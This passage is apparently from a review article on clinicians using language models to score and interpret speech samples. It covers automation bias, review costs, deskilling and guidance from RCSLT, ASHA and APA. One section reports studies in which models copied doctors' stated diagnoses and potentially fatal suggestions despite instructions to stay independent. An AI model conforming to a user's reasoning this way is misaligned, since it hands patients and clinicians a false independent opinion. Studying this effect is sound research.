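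Nobody tested whether the respondents could spot the errors. The experiments with doctors and students give reason to doubt it, because people who have accepted a wrong answer usually don't know it, and so have no reason to lower their estimate of how well they spot errors. Only 15 of the 264 respondents were speech-language pathologists, and ten of those used AI, so the 84 per cent mostly reflects occupational and physical therapists.

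Clancy and colleagues' results also suggest that clinicians use AI for more than paperwork. When 136 users described what they did in their own words, 80 mentioned supporting patient care and 75 mentioned administration, although the paper's highlights describe users' tasks as primarily administrative. Treatment planning was one of the most common uses, with 37 mentions, and a wrong suggestion there can affect a patient even if nobody used AI for the assessment.

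Approval from clinicians is also weak evidence of accuracy. Altaib and colleagues describe a study in which Birol and colleagues had 15 practising speech-language pathologists rate ChatGPT-4's work. The ratings were mostly high for report writing and clinical decision support, but more variable for planning therapy and creating materials. High ratings could mean that the output was good or that the raters missed errors in it. Planting known errors in some of the output would help to distinguish these explanations.

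### When clinicians reject good advice

Clinicians can also trust a model too little. In Goh and colleagues' trial, doctors who could consult GPT-4 gained almost nothing from it. They scored 76 per cent, while GPT-4 working alone had a median score of 92 per cent on the same cases.

Goh and colleagues suggest that the doctors may have written poor prompts, stuck to their first impressions or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted them, but they did not test these explanations. Only the last two clearly involve rejecting good advice, since a doctor who writes a poor prompt may never see the correct answer. Some doctors in Qazi and colleagues' trial may also have rejected good advice. Those given error-free advice scored only 90.5 per cent for their top diagnosis, although some of them had not looked at the advice.

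Too much and too little trust can coexist in the same person. A simple way to measure this is to calculate how far a clinician moves towards the AI's score:

weight given to the AI = (final score − clinician's own score) / (AI's score − clinician's own score)

A weight of 0 means the clinician ignored the AI, and 1 means the clinician adopted its score. In the earlier description of the Cat Rescue drawing, 13 of 22 words were correct information units, or 59 per cent. Suppose a model wrongly accepts the six-word comment "It's hard to see that" and reports 19 of 22, or 86 per cent. If a clinician first scores the sample correctly at 59 per cent but then settles on 75, the model's weight is (75 − 59) / (86 − 59) = 0.59. It should have been 0, because the clinician's first score was correct.

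Now suppose the clinician had wrongly credited "He" and scored 14 of 22, or 64 per cent, while the model correctly reported 59 per cent. The right weight is then 1, and a clinician who keeps the 64 rejects good advice. Someone who gives every suggestion a weight of about 0.5 is too trusting in the first case and too sceptical in the second, although their average weight looks reasonable. Telling clinicians to be more sceptical of all suggestions would reduce the first error but increase the second. They need a way to tell which suggestions are wrong, and the medical students could not do that reliably.

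Whether caution is justified also depends on the task. Speech-language pathologists have good reason to distrust the small models that inflated the share of correct information units by a third, but less reason to reject help with finding story elements, where DeepSeek-R1 came fairly close to human agreement on Mandarin narratives. Clinicians who do not otherwise analyse language samples may also be left with no analysis if they reject an imperfect one.

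### From doctors to speech-language pathologists

None of the studies described here gave speech-language pathologists a faulty transcript analysis to see whether they would correct it. The results from doctors are therefore indirect evidence, and they apply better to some tasks than others.

Sánchez proposes that clinicians benefit from AI when they can easily check its output. This is still a hypothesis, but it would explain why AI has done well in breast screening despite the experiments on automation bias. In MASAI, a Swedish trial with 105,934 women, radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading. A radiologist can check a mark on a mammogram by looking at that spot, whereas checking a diagnosis written in fluent prose requires much the same reasoning as making one.

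Interpreting a speech sample is closest to the second situation. If a language model writes that a child's errors suggest a language disorder and recommends work on verb endings, the clinician has to reconsider the whole sample to check this. Qazi and colleagues' results probably apply best here, because the doctors in their study also had to judge a written recommendation about a whole case.

A label such as "aphasia" or "no aphasia" is even harder to check because it comes without any reasoning. The clinician can only compare it with other tests and with what the family reports. An explanation may not help much, since GPT-4o often applied a correct rule in its explanations in the Stanford tests and still reached the wrong answer.

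Labels on individual words are the easiest to check. A clinician can replay a few seconds of the recording and hear whether a child said "want" or "wants". But checking the marked words mainly catches false marks. To find errors the program missed, the clinician must also check the unmarked words, which uses up much of the time saved. TalkTag, the fine-tuned tool for marking grammatical errors, missed about one error in four on its test set. A clinician who reviewed only its marks would be in the same position as the breast-screening readers when the AI missed a cancer.

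The error rate in the radiology experiment is also more realistic for speech than for mammograms. After the first ten suggestions, Dratsch and colleagues made 30 per cent of the rest wrong. That is far above the error rate of clinical imaging systems, but it is almost exactly the share of words that Llama-3.1-8B mislabelled in the aphasia study. Errors that frequent might at least make a clinician suspicious early on. A stronger model would make fewer errors, which is better for patients overall but gives clinicians less reason to keep checking.

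Unlike the doctors in these trials, who had only a written case, speech-language pathologists have usually met the patient and heard the speech themselves, so they may notice when an analysis does not fit. This advantage is smaller if a colleague or assistant made the recording, or if the clinician reads the analysis weeks later.

The doctors in Pakistan had an average of 12.5 minutes per case and no other work to do. Many school clinicians, by contrast, would presumably use AI because they are short of time. A clinician who uses a model to save half an hour is unlikely to spend that time checking its output.

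Researchers could test this directly without much difficulty by giving clinicians the same recordings and transcripts and randomly assigning them to work with no AI analysis, a correct one or one with planted errors. Including a group without AI would show whether an incorrect analysis makes clinicians perform worse than they would alone or only deprives them of the help a correct one gives. Qazi and colleagues' design could not distinguish the two. The planted errors should include both false marks and missing marks, with results reported separately for each. Clinicians should also be free to decide whether to replay the recording, as they would be in an ordinary clinic.

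## Which forms of human checking work?

Pittman and colleagues suggest that language models could score correct information units as long as a person checks the output. But saying that a clinician reviews the output doesn't specify what the clinician looks at, how long the review takes or how many errors the clinician finds.

### What a review costs

In one study, Llama-3.1-8B had the best F1 score of the models tested but still mislabelled 29 per cent of the words. At that rate, a 200-word sample would contain about 58 errors, with nothing to distinguish them from the 142 correct labels. To find them, a reviewer has to check every word against the scoring rules, which is most of the work of scoring the sample by hand.

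At the rates estimated earlier, about 52 of the 58 errors would be words that Llama wrongly accepted, and only six would be words that it wrongly rejected. The patient's score therefore depends on how many errors the reviewer catches:

| Errors caught | Errors left in 200 words | Words counted as informative |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58 | 90% |
| Half | 29 | 79% |
| 90 per cent | 6 | 70% |
| All | 0 | 68% |

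These figures assume that the reviewer catches both kinds of error equally often and adds no new ones. Even the very experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment caught slightly fewer than half of the errors. Uneven reviewing can also raise the score of a patient who has not changed. If a clinician catches 90 per cent of the errors before treatment and half of them afterwards, the score rises from 70 to 79 per cent.

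Reviewing also has to be faster than scoring, or there is no point in using the model. For a sample of N words,

time saved = N × (s − r) − k × c

where s is the time to score a word by hand, r the time to review a label, k the number of corrections and c the time each correction takes. Suppose these times are 3, 2 and 4 seconds. Scoring 200 words by hand then takes 10 minutes. Reviewing them takes 6 minutes 40 seconds, and correcting 52 of the 58 errors adds nearly three and a half minutes, so the clinician saves nothing. If the model made only ten errors and the clinician corrected nine, the review would take about 7 minutes 15 seconds and save over a quarter of the time. The seconds are invented, but a more accurate model clearly saves time in two ways, because it leaves fewer errors in the record and fewer corrections to make.

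### Should the clinician judge first?

People can resist a wrong suggestion by committing to a judgement before they see it. Researchers call this a cognitive forcing function because it makes people think the problem through. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) found that such functions reduced overreliance more than explanations of the AI's recommendation did. They helped most with people who enjoy effortful thinking, and people tended to perform better with the systems they liked less.

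Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence in psychiatry, in which three forcing methods failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations. *Who Does What?* (2026) notes that some forcing functions may worsen automation bias.

Experts can also abandon a correct first judgement after seeing an AI's prediction. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then repeat the task two weeks later with an AI's predictions. The AI improved their accuracy overall, but they gave up a correct estimate because of wrong AI advice at a rate of about 7 per cent. The AI's prediction carried nearly as much weight in the final answer as the expert's own earlier estimate. Time pressure increased that weight and made the errors from overturned estimates larger,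 but not more frequent.

Seeing an AI's assessment sometimes changes only how confident people are in their own. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists rated mammograms and then saw the AI's assessment. When they changed a rating, it was often because the AI had flagged something they had overlooked. When they changed only their confidence, it was mainly because they trusted the AI more than themselves. A clinician assessing a speech sample could likewise feel reassured by an AI score that matches their own without listening to the recording again.

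### What happens when the output comes first

Seeing the AI's output first can influence a decision even if the AI only lists options. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) tested this with clinicians choosing treatment plans. In the three cases where the AI listed poor options, clinicians who saw the list chose one of those plans 17.8 per cent of the time, compared with 1.8 per cent for clinicians without AI. When the options were good, seeing them raised the share choosing a listed plan from 29.7 to 57.2 per cent.

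Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (*npj Digital Medicine*), gave 70 American doctors up to six written cases in an hour. They randomly assigned 27 doctors to see an AI's analysis before answering and 43 to answer first, with the chance to revise after seeing it. The AI was a version of GPT-4 instructed to analyse each case independently, then compare its analysis with the doctor's and comment on the differences.

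| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with conventional resources | 75% |
| Doctors who answered before seeing the AI | 82% |
| Doctors who saw the AI first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

(The abstract's figure of 90 per cent for the AI alone seems to be the median.) The 3-point difference between the two orders could easily be chance (95 per cent confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). But the doctors who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, a statistically significant difference.

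That favours showing the output first, but only if the model is usually right. The researchers planted no errors, and the AI alone outscored the doctors alone, so making doctors follow it more closely would tend to raise the doctors' scores. Closely following a model that inflates a patient's score by a third would do harm. The 75 per cent also comes from the first answers of doctors who then saw the AI's output, so some of their improvement may come from a second look at the case. After they saw the output, their scores on the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

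### Keeping the model's opinion independent

Clinicians who make their own judgement first can bias the model's answer if they then show it that judgement. Everett and colleagues examined 58 of their cases, in which the AI was supposed to produce an independent list of diagnoses. Its list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48 per cent of the time when it had seen them, compared with 3 per cent when it had not.

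Lopez, Everett and colleagues confirmed the effect in a larger study, *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (March 2026). They tested eight models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 61 published hospital cases, running some at several reasoning settings for a total of 21 versions. Each version analysed the cases first without and then with a doctor's diagnoses and proposed next steps, under instructions not to mimic the doctor. With the doctor's input, the share of runs that included at least three of the doctor's diagnoses rose from 65.8 to 93.5 per cent. For next steps, it rose from 20.3 to 53.8 per cent.

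The models copied bad reasoning as well as good. When the doctor's list omitted the correct diagnosis, the models included it less often than when they worked alone, by 5.4 points on average. GPT-4o's rate fell by 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro's hardly changed. When the doctor's list contained the correct diagnosis, the average rose by 20.4 points, but some of that gain presumably came from copying the list.

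If a clinician writes "I suspect agrammatic aphasia" above a transcript, the model may therefore repeat that suspicion as if it were an independent opinion. Lopez and colleagues recommend getting the model's analysis before entering any human reasoning, at least with models that conform easily. If the clinician has already shared a view, admitting doubt can help. In tests of three models, adding a statement such as "I am not confident in my reasoning" recovered the correct diagnoses that the models had missed because of a misleading list.

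A clinician can follow this advice and still judge first, by writing down a judgement, keeping it out of the prompt and comparing it with the AI's output afterwards. Neither study tested this arrangement, but it prevents the clinician's first judgement and the AI's output from influencing each other.

### Showing the passages behind each score

A model can also quote the words that support each score, so the clinician does not have to search for them. Whether this helps seems to depend on how much effort checking takes. *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking took less effort than doing the task.

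*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports an experiment with a task similar to marking grammatical errors. The 210 participants corrected short written texts with AI suggestions, some of which were wrong. Partial explanations reduced reliance on the wrong suggestions, and full explanations reduced it more.

Quotations work well for checking story elements. If a model marks the dog's goal as stated and quotes the child's words "wanted to eat them", the clinician can check this in seconds, and a simple program can confirm that the words are in the transcript. Quotations add little to the scoring of correct information units, because the quoted passage is just the word being scored and the hard part is applying the rule. They also can't show what the model missed, so someone has to read the whole story to confirm that a child never mentioned the dog noticing the sausages.

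Accurate quotations may still mislead someone checking an overall rating, because a few odd remarks can be real but unrepresentative of the speech sample. A highlighted passage also does not prove that the model based its rating on that passage. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* makes the same point about the coloured maps that some imaging systems produce to show which areas influenced a result.

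### Marking uncertain items

Review would be much faster if the model could flag the labels most likely to be wrong. Suppose it flags 60 of the 200 words, and 40 of the 58 errors are among them. A clinician who checks only those 60 and corrects every error there still leaves 18 errors, or 9 per cent of the sample. Flags can help a clinician decide where to look hardest, but skipping the unflagged words is justified only if few of them are mislabelled.

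One way to produce flags is to run the model several times and see which answers change. Lopez and colleagues ran every case 20 times. On average, the models repeated 32.1 per cent of the doctor's potentially fatal suggestions in at least one run, but only 5.3 per cent in more than half of the runs. Keeping only the next steps that appeared in more than half of the runs would have removed most of the dangerous ones and kept 73 per cent of the helpful ones.

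Repeated runs do not expose a mistake that a model makes every time. GPT-4o repeated 29.6 per cent of the potentially fatal suggestions in more than half of its runs. Llama's tendency to accept nearly every word is probably also a consistent error, so repeated runs would flag few of its mistakes. The probabilities behind a label might work better where the software shows them, since they were informative in Lin and colleagues' autism study.

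Some systems send flagged items to a second person. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* describes a platform for marking eye disease that requires two clinicians to review flagged cases. The platform's developers say they have not yet studied how often clinicians confirm a wrong mark.

### Scoring a random share twice

Researchers who score speech by hand routinely have someone rescore part of the material, often about a fifth. A clinic could check a model's output the same way, by scoring a random fifth of the utterances by hand. In the 200-word sample, this would cover about 40 words, of which a model like Llama would get about 12 wrong. Finding those 12 errors is enough to show that the model's labels are unusable, but correcting them leaves the other 46 in place.

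Checking 40 words is much less informative when the model is good. If 2 per cent of its labels are wrong, the check has a 45 per cent chance of finding no errors. If a clinic instead pools results across patients, checking 400 words from ten samples, and finds no errors, the true error rate is probably below about 0.75 per cent. This calculation treats errors as independent, but in practice they tend to cluster in the speech of the most impaired patients, so the sample should include such patients.

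The second scorer must not see the model's labels. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, a study of eye photographs, points out that resolving disagreements can correct an AI's error only if the human readers do not share it. A second scorer who has seen the labels is more likely to repeat the model's error, and a repeated error produces no disagreement to resolve.

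### Loss of skill

All of these arrangements assume that the clinician can score the sample without help. The best-known evidence that AI can weaken such a skill comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced polyp-detection software. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of these colonoscopies before the introduction and 22.4 per cent after.

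Critics have suggested other explanations. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London notes that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been tired or hurried. Osmani also doubts that doctors averaging more than 27 years' experience would lose a skill in three months. The workload rose mainly because Poland had suspended its national screening programme, which let the centres take more people from the waiting list. This may also have changed the mix of patients. Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of colonoscopies in the second period, a lower rate than without AI in the first.

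In a letter with the same title, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that once a tool does a task reliably, clinicians may practise it less and turn to other parts of the job. They consider this unsafe only if clinicians can no longer cope when the tool fails, and recommend regular practice with the AI switched off. In reply, Budzyń and two colleagues describe the study as hypothesis-generating.

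Two other studies found no clear decline. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) analysed 4,712 patients at a single centre over three years and found that detection without AI held steady. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors before, during and after a period with AI. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp of at least 5 mm after the AI was removed were 0.93 times the odds before it was introduced (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12), which is compatible with no change or a modest loss. The Polish study's estimate was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89). The intervals overlap, so the two results do not necessarily conflict.

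The Norwegian results for less experienced doctors matter more for students. With AI, these doctors found polyps in 39.5 per cent of colonoscopies, up from 31.9 per cent. After the AI was removed, their results were no longer significantly better than at the start, after adjustment for differences between patients. They apparently learned little from using it, though some did fewer than 30 colonoscopies in the last phase.

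Even these doctors had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the study, whereas a speech-language pathology student who starts with a language model may never score a sample alone. If the model counts "He" as correct before the speaker has said who that is, the student may learn that the word counts and then approve the same error in every later review. A clinician would still formally check the model's scores, but the check would not correct the error.

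It would be sensible for students to score by hand until they agree with a trained rater about as often as trained raters agree with each other, and only then use a model. They would also need to keep scoring some samples unaided. Levartovsky and Kopylov, in the same set of letters, recommend similar sessions without AI for endoscopy trainees. No study has yet shown that such sessions preserve the skill.

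### A procedure for one speech sample

Suppose a clinician has a 200-word description of the Cat Rescue drawing and wants to know what share of the words are correct information units. The following procedure combines the arrangements above. The evidence for it comes from other fields, and nobody has tested the whole procedure.

1. The clinician checks the transcript against the recording and restores any repetitions, false starts and wrong words that the software removed. There is good evidence that recognisers make such changes, but this particular check is a reasoned proposal.

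2. Before using the model, the clinician writes down a brief impression of how well the speaker conveyed the scene, then scores a random fifth of the utterances by hand. Experiments give mixed support for judging first. Scoring a random share comes from research practice.

3. The model receives the transcript, a description of the drawing and the scoring rules, but no diagnosis, impression or hand scores. This step has the most direct evidence, from the two studies in which models echoed doctors' reasoning.

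4. The clinician compares the two sets of labels for the hand-scored words. If more than four of about 40 differ, the clinician discards the model's labels and scores the whole sample by hand. The limit is a proposal, based on trained raters disagreeing about roughly one word in ten. If errors are independent, a model that is wrong about 29 per cent of words would pass less than once in 100 samples, and one that is wrong about 5 per cent would pass 95 times. But a model that is wrong about 15 per cent would still pass about one time in four.

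5. For that reason, the clinician reviews every remaining label while listening to the recording, starting with any that the model flagged as uncertain. The case for reading all of them rests on the arithmetic above and on the breast-screening readers who missed cancers that the AI had not marked.

6. A conventional program, not the language model, counts the final labels. This is a reasoned proposal.

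7. The clinician writes the interpretation before asking the model whether anything is missing, and accepts an addition only after checking the passage that supports it. The trial with planted errors in ChatGPT's advice is a reason for this caution, but it did not test whether writing first helps.

8. The clinician saves the first impression, the hand scores, the model's labels and the final labels, together with the prompt, the model's version and the time the review took. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends keeping the first decision, the AI's result and the final decision, so that reviewers can find cases where a correct judgement became a wrong one. Recording the time is an addition to that advice. If after ten or twenty samples the review takes as long as scoring by hand, the clinic has no reason to keep using the model for this task.

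## What do professional bodies and regulators ask for?

Professional bodies agree that the clinician is responsible for any AI output used in an assessment, but they give little advice on how to find mistakes in it. The law is more specific in places, but some of its rules have not taken effect yet, and others depend on the software's intended use.

### Britain's principles and how they changed

The Royal College of Speech and Language Therapists (RCSLT) provides the profession's main guidance in Britain, *Artificial intelligence (AI)*, a set of twelve principles from May 2026. It offers them as advice to help therapists ask the right questions about a new tool. Therapists must still follow the standards of their regulator, the Health and Care Professions Council.

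RCSLT says that an AI tool used to support an assessment must meet appropriate clinical and medical-device standards, and that the therapist should review and verify all of its output before using it. The therapist remains accountable for every clinical decision and cannot delegate that responsibility to the tool. RCSLT also warns that AI may be less accurate in multilingual settings, for atypical speech and for speech that differs from the training data. At least one of these conditions applies to most of the people whose speech a therapist would record.

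RCSLT had consulted its members on a draft, RCSLT's *Artificial Intelligence principles for safe and ethical practice* (2026), in February. The final version asks less of the tools and more of the therapist:

| | February draft | May principles |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | "Robust evidence" that outcomes are equal or better for the intended patients | "Appropriate evidence or a clear rationale", depending on the risk |
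| Medical-device standards | Apply to every AI tool | Apply to tools that support diagnosis, assessment or treatment |
| Consent | Patients must consent to AI tools in their care | Therapists should seek consent where AI directly influences assessment, decisions or therapy, or uses personal data |
| Bias | Regular checks required | Therapists should be aware of possible bias and act on unequal effects |
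| Review of output | General "professional oversight" | Therapists should review and verify all output before use |
| Loss of skill | Not mentioned | Warning that over-reliance may erode skills |

RCSLT gives no reasons for these changes in the final document. Some of them make little difference to the analysis of speech samples. This analysis is part of an assessment, so the device standards still apply and therapists should still seek consent.

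The change on evidence matters more. Under the draft, a clinic could hardly have used a language model to score correct information units, because nobody has shown that patients do at least as well when a model does the scoring. Under the final version, a therapist might count a lack of time to analyse the sample as a clear rationale for using the model. This could be reasonable, since an imperfect analysis can be better than none, but it makes the therapist's review the main protection against a poor tool.

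The weaker wording on bias is harder to defend. A therapist who knows that speech recognisers do worse on some dialects may still not know whether the recogniser inserted an "is" into a particular child's transcript. Someone has to compare transcripts with recordings to find out, and the regular checks in the draft would have given services a reason to do so.

### Speech-language pathologists in America and Australia

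The American Speech-Language-Hearing Association (ASHA) binds its members and certificate holders to a Code of Ethics and advises them on AI in undated web pages. ASHA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Clinicians in Audiology and Speech-Language Pathology* says that the code makes clinicians responsible for evaluating any technology they use. It adds that there is little regulation of these tools so far, and that anyone who claims a tool is effective must have evidence.

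ASHA's clearest statement on assessment is in *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, which is mostly about saving time on therapy materials and paperwork. ASHA writes that "absent your clinical expertise", AI cannot be trusted to interpret diagnostic data, individualise care or replace professional judgement. Under this guidance, a clinician could still let a model draft an interpretation of a speech sample and then apply clinical expertise to the draft. But clinical expertise did not fully protect the doctors in Qazi and colleagues' trial from the errors planted in ChatGPT's advice.

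ASHA also publishes a series of pages called *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Considerations*. The page on ethical responsibility lists four steps to take before signing or sharing a document written by AI: read the terms of use, understand the tool's purpose and limitations, read the text to make sure nothing relevant is missing, and correct the errors. The examples in the series include a report template, a leaflet for families, billing codes and goals for a pupil's education plan, but none involves scoring or labelling a speech sample.

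ASHA also recommends using its Evidence Maps, which summarise research, to verify what generative AI has written. The maps can help clinicians check a general claim, such as whether a therapy works for a certain kind of aphasia, but not whether "he" counts as a correct information unit in a particular transcript.

Speech Pathology Australia addressed the subject earlier, in a position statement called *Artificial Intelligence in Speech Pathology: Ethical Considerations*. The statement was new in May 2024, when the association released a podcast episode called *Ethical AI in Speech Pathology, part 1*. ASHA describes the statement as guidance on the ethical principles and obligations of professionals who use AI. Position statements set out the association's views, while its Ethics Board enforces its Code of Ethics. The original statement could not draw on the Stanford benchmark or Pittman and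 colleagues' aphasia test, because neither had appeared by May 2024.

### Psychologists who assess

Psychologists often assess people for dementia and mental illness, so their rules also matter for speech analysis. The American Psychological Association (APA)'s *Ethical guidance for AI in the professional practice of health service psychology* (2025) advises psychologists who provide health services on topics including consent, bias, privacy, accuracy and human oversight. APA's *Companion Checklist* (2026) is for psychologists deciding whether to adopt a particular tool. APA calls the checklist preliminary, endorses no products, and tells psychologists to use their own judgement and take legal advice.

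APA may adopt more demanding rules. Its *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2024) is a draft revision of its ethics code. The new standards would be enforceable, so APA's ethics committee could open a case against a member who broke them, and state licensing boards could also adopt them. According to APA's *Ethics Committee Presents*, the revision was still a draft in August 2026, when the task force working on it was due to discuss public comments at the association's convention. The existing code applies until APA adopts the revision.

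Several standards in the draft bear on speech analysis. Psychologists who use AI would have to make reasonable efforts to establish or review evidence that it is valid for the intended use, and to identify its limitations. They would have to choose automated scoring services based on such evidence. They would remain responsible for how they apply and interpret the scores, and for any findings or recommendations that AI produced. Another standard would require them to tailor computer-based interpretations to the individual patient.

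The draft is the most useful professional text on validity because it includes the words "intended use". Suppose a psychologist wants to screen patients at a memory clinic with a program that was 90 per cent accurate on the standard dementia recordings. Under the draft, the psychologist would have to look for evidence that the program can tell Alzheimer's disease from depression and other causes, and would find little.

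In its guidelines, the Australian Psychological Society (APS) also holds psychologists fully responsible for anything the technology produces. In an APS article about the guidelines, a psychologist warns that some note-taking programs now suggest next steps for a client. Clinicians who adopted such a program only to save typing might start to rely on these suggestions.

### Consent

ASHA's Code of Ethics requires clinicians to obtain informed consent about the "technology employed" as well as the service itself. ASHA's advice on how this applies to AI is less clear. According to its page about consent, clinicians must tell patients when they use generative AI in sessions, but whether they must tell families about their AI tools may depend on state law.

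The words "in sessions" leave out AI analysis of speech samples after a session. For example, a clinician might record a child without using AI and give the transcript to a language model the next day. The code's broader wording seems to cover this case. RCSLT covers it more clearly by advising therapists to seek consent whenever AI directly influences an assessment.

Many people who give speech samples will find a consent form hard to understand. Someone with aphasia may need short sentences, pictures and extra time, and someone with dementia may not be able to decide alone. RCSLT says the consent discussion should take account of the person's communication needs. Under ASHA's code, clinicians who suspect that a person's decision-making ability is diminished should seek authorisation from someone such as a legal representative.

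Consent also has to include a real option to refuse. In one of ASHA's examples, a patient does not want an AI captioning tool to record the appointment, so the audiologist uses a whiteboard. RCSLT says patients should be able to get support directly from a therapist. If a patient refuses AI analysis of a speech sample, the alternative is for the clinician to analyze it by hand, which is another reason for clinicians to keep that skill.

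### Patient data

RCSLT is strictest about privacy. It says therapists must not give an AI tool speech samples, transcripts or recordings that could identify someone, unless their organisation has formally approved the tool for secure clinical use. Deleting the patient's name may not be enough, because the rule for public tools also covers details that could identify someone when combined. For example, a child at play might mention a brother, a teacher and a street, and a recording also contains the child's voice.

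ASHA gives similar advice on the ASHA page about security. Clinicians should assume that no generative AI tool complies with HIPAA, the American health privacy law, unless their organisation's privacy, legal or compliance staff have vetted it. Paying for an account does not change this. ASHA also warns against naming a rare disorder in a prompt if only one patient in the practice has it, and tells clinicians to treat the names of clinics and other organisations like patients' names. (Many school records come under a separate education privacy law, FERPA.)

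ASHA bases this advice on the claim that generative AI tools save everything users type in order to learn from it. That is not true of every tool, because a model running on a clinic's own computers need not send data anywhere. APA's draft code accepts only "secured and closed systems", which would allow clinicians to prepare patient records with a local model.

Privacy rules can also reduce accuracy. The models that a clinic can easily run itself are small, and small models have done worst at scoring, so a therapist who uses one to comply may have to correct more errors. An organisation can avoid this trade-off by approving a secure commercial service, but an individual therapist usually cannot.

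### How the documents compare

This table compares RCSLT's principles and ASHA's guidance with APA's draft code, which has the most detailed standards on assessment.

| | RCSLT | ASHA | APA's draft code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force | Advice | Binding code, plus advice on AI | Enforceable if adopted |
| Who is responsible | The therapist | The clinician | The psychologist, including for automated scoring |
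| Consent | Should seek it where AI directly influences assessment | Must obtain it for the technology used | Required for assessment, with some exceptions, and before recording |
| Patient data | Only in approved systems | Only in vetted tools | Only in secured and closed systems when preparing records |
| Proof of validity | Appropriate evidence or a clear rationale | Evidence for any claim that a tool is effective | Evidence for the intended use |
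| Training | Employers should provide it | Clinicians should learn a tool's limits | Psychologists must keep up with the technologies they use |
| How to check output | Review and verify all of it | Read the text and correct errors | Make "sufficient efforts" to ensure that the technology analyses data accurately |

The guidance in the last row is the weakest. All three bodies expect the clinician to catch mistakes, but none specifies how to check a set of scores.

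Suppose two therapists each receive a transcript that Llama-3.1-8B has labelled. One replays the recording and checks every word against the scoring rules, while the other reads the labels, corrects the few that look odd and signs the report. Both could say they had reviewed and verified the output, but the second therapist's report would probably still contain most of the model's errors.

ASHA's instruction to read the text and correct errors suits a treatment note better than an analysis of a speech sample. The clinician was in the room and will probably notice if the note describes something that did not happen, but a wrong label on a word is harder to notice.

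Making clinicians responsible still has some value, because patients know whom to hold to account and a clinic can't blame the software. But nearly all the AI users in Clancy and colleagues' survey already accepted this responsibility, and clinicians lack a reliable way to find the software's errors.

### Are broad principles enough?

Professional bodies can reasonably argue that broad principles last longer than rules about particular tools. *Ethical Considerations for AI in Psychological Assessment Practice and Training* (2026), an article in the journal *Assessment*, notes that ethics codes are often vague on purpose so that different professionals can apply them in different situations. Speech recognition shows how quickly a specific rule can go out of date. In 2023, a professional body could have advised clinicians to avoid Whisper because it invented text and its commercial competitors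 did not. Researchers have since found invented text in several newer systems.

A single rule would also suit some tasks badly. Scoring a fifth of the output twice, for example, is unnecessary when a therapist asks a model for picture-naming game ideas. RCSLT likewise says that safeguards should depend on the level of risk. There is also little evidence on which to base a detailed rule, because nobody has tested methods of review with speech-language pathologists.

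A professional body can specify a method for checking output without naming a tool. Having a second person rescore part of the material, for example, works the same way whether the first scorer was a student, CLAN or a language model. A body could also ask clinicians to record how they checked the output and how many errors they found, and let them choose the method. These bodies already give detailed instructions on privacy, and ASHA, for example, tells clinicians to turn off an app's access to their contacts.

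The Royal College of Speech and Language Therapists (RCSLT) requires organisations introducing AI to carry out "pilot or evaluation activity" and have a clear process for reporting incidents. It does not specify what a pilot should measure. For speech samples, a useful pilot would count the errors that remain after the therapist's review, because those errors reach the patient's record.

### When software counts as a medical device

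If a speech-analysis program counts as a medical device, its maker has to meet safety rules that apply regardless of how closely clinicians check its output. RCSLT tells British therapists that any AI tool supporting diagnosis, assessment or treatment must comply with device regulations and carry a CE or UKCA safety mark where the law requires one. It does not explain how this applies to general tools such as ChatGPT, which it describes as "not designed specifically for clinical use".

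In the United States, the answer depends on a test in the 21st Century Cures Act, which Congress passed in December 2016. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which the agency issued on 29 January, explains how the FDA interprets it. The guidance is not binding, but the statute is. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), an analysis by a law firm, explains that the FDA divides software that supports clinical decisions into "device" and "non-device". To count as non-device software, it has to meet four conditions:

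1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals or patterns from equipment that takes measurements from the body.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms and test results.
3. It gives a health professional recommendations about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition, and does not replace the professional's judgement.
4. It enables the professional to "independently review the basis" for the recommendations, so that the professional does not rely mainly on them.

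The first condition could apply differently to software that analyses recordings and software that analyses transcripts. The FDA says a signal typically requires a laboratory test or a system that measures the body for a medical purpose, often continuously. A program that searches a recording for pauses or a strained voice plausibly fits this description, which would make it a device even if it explains its results well. A transcript typed by a clinician looks more like medical information. A program that transcribes a recording and then analyses the text is harder to classify, because it still starts from the sound.

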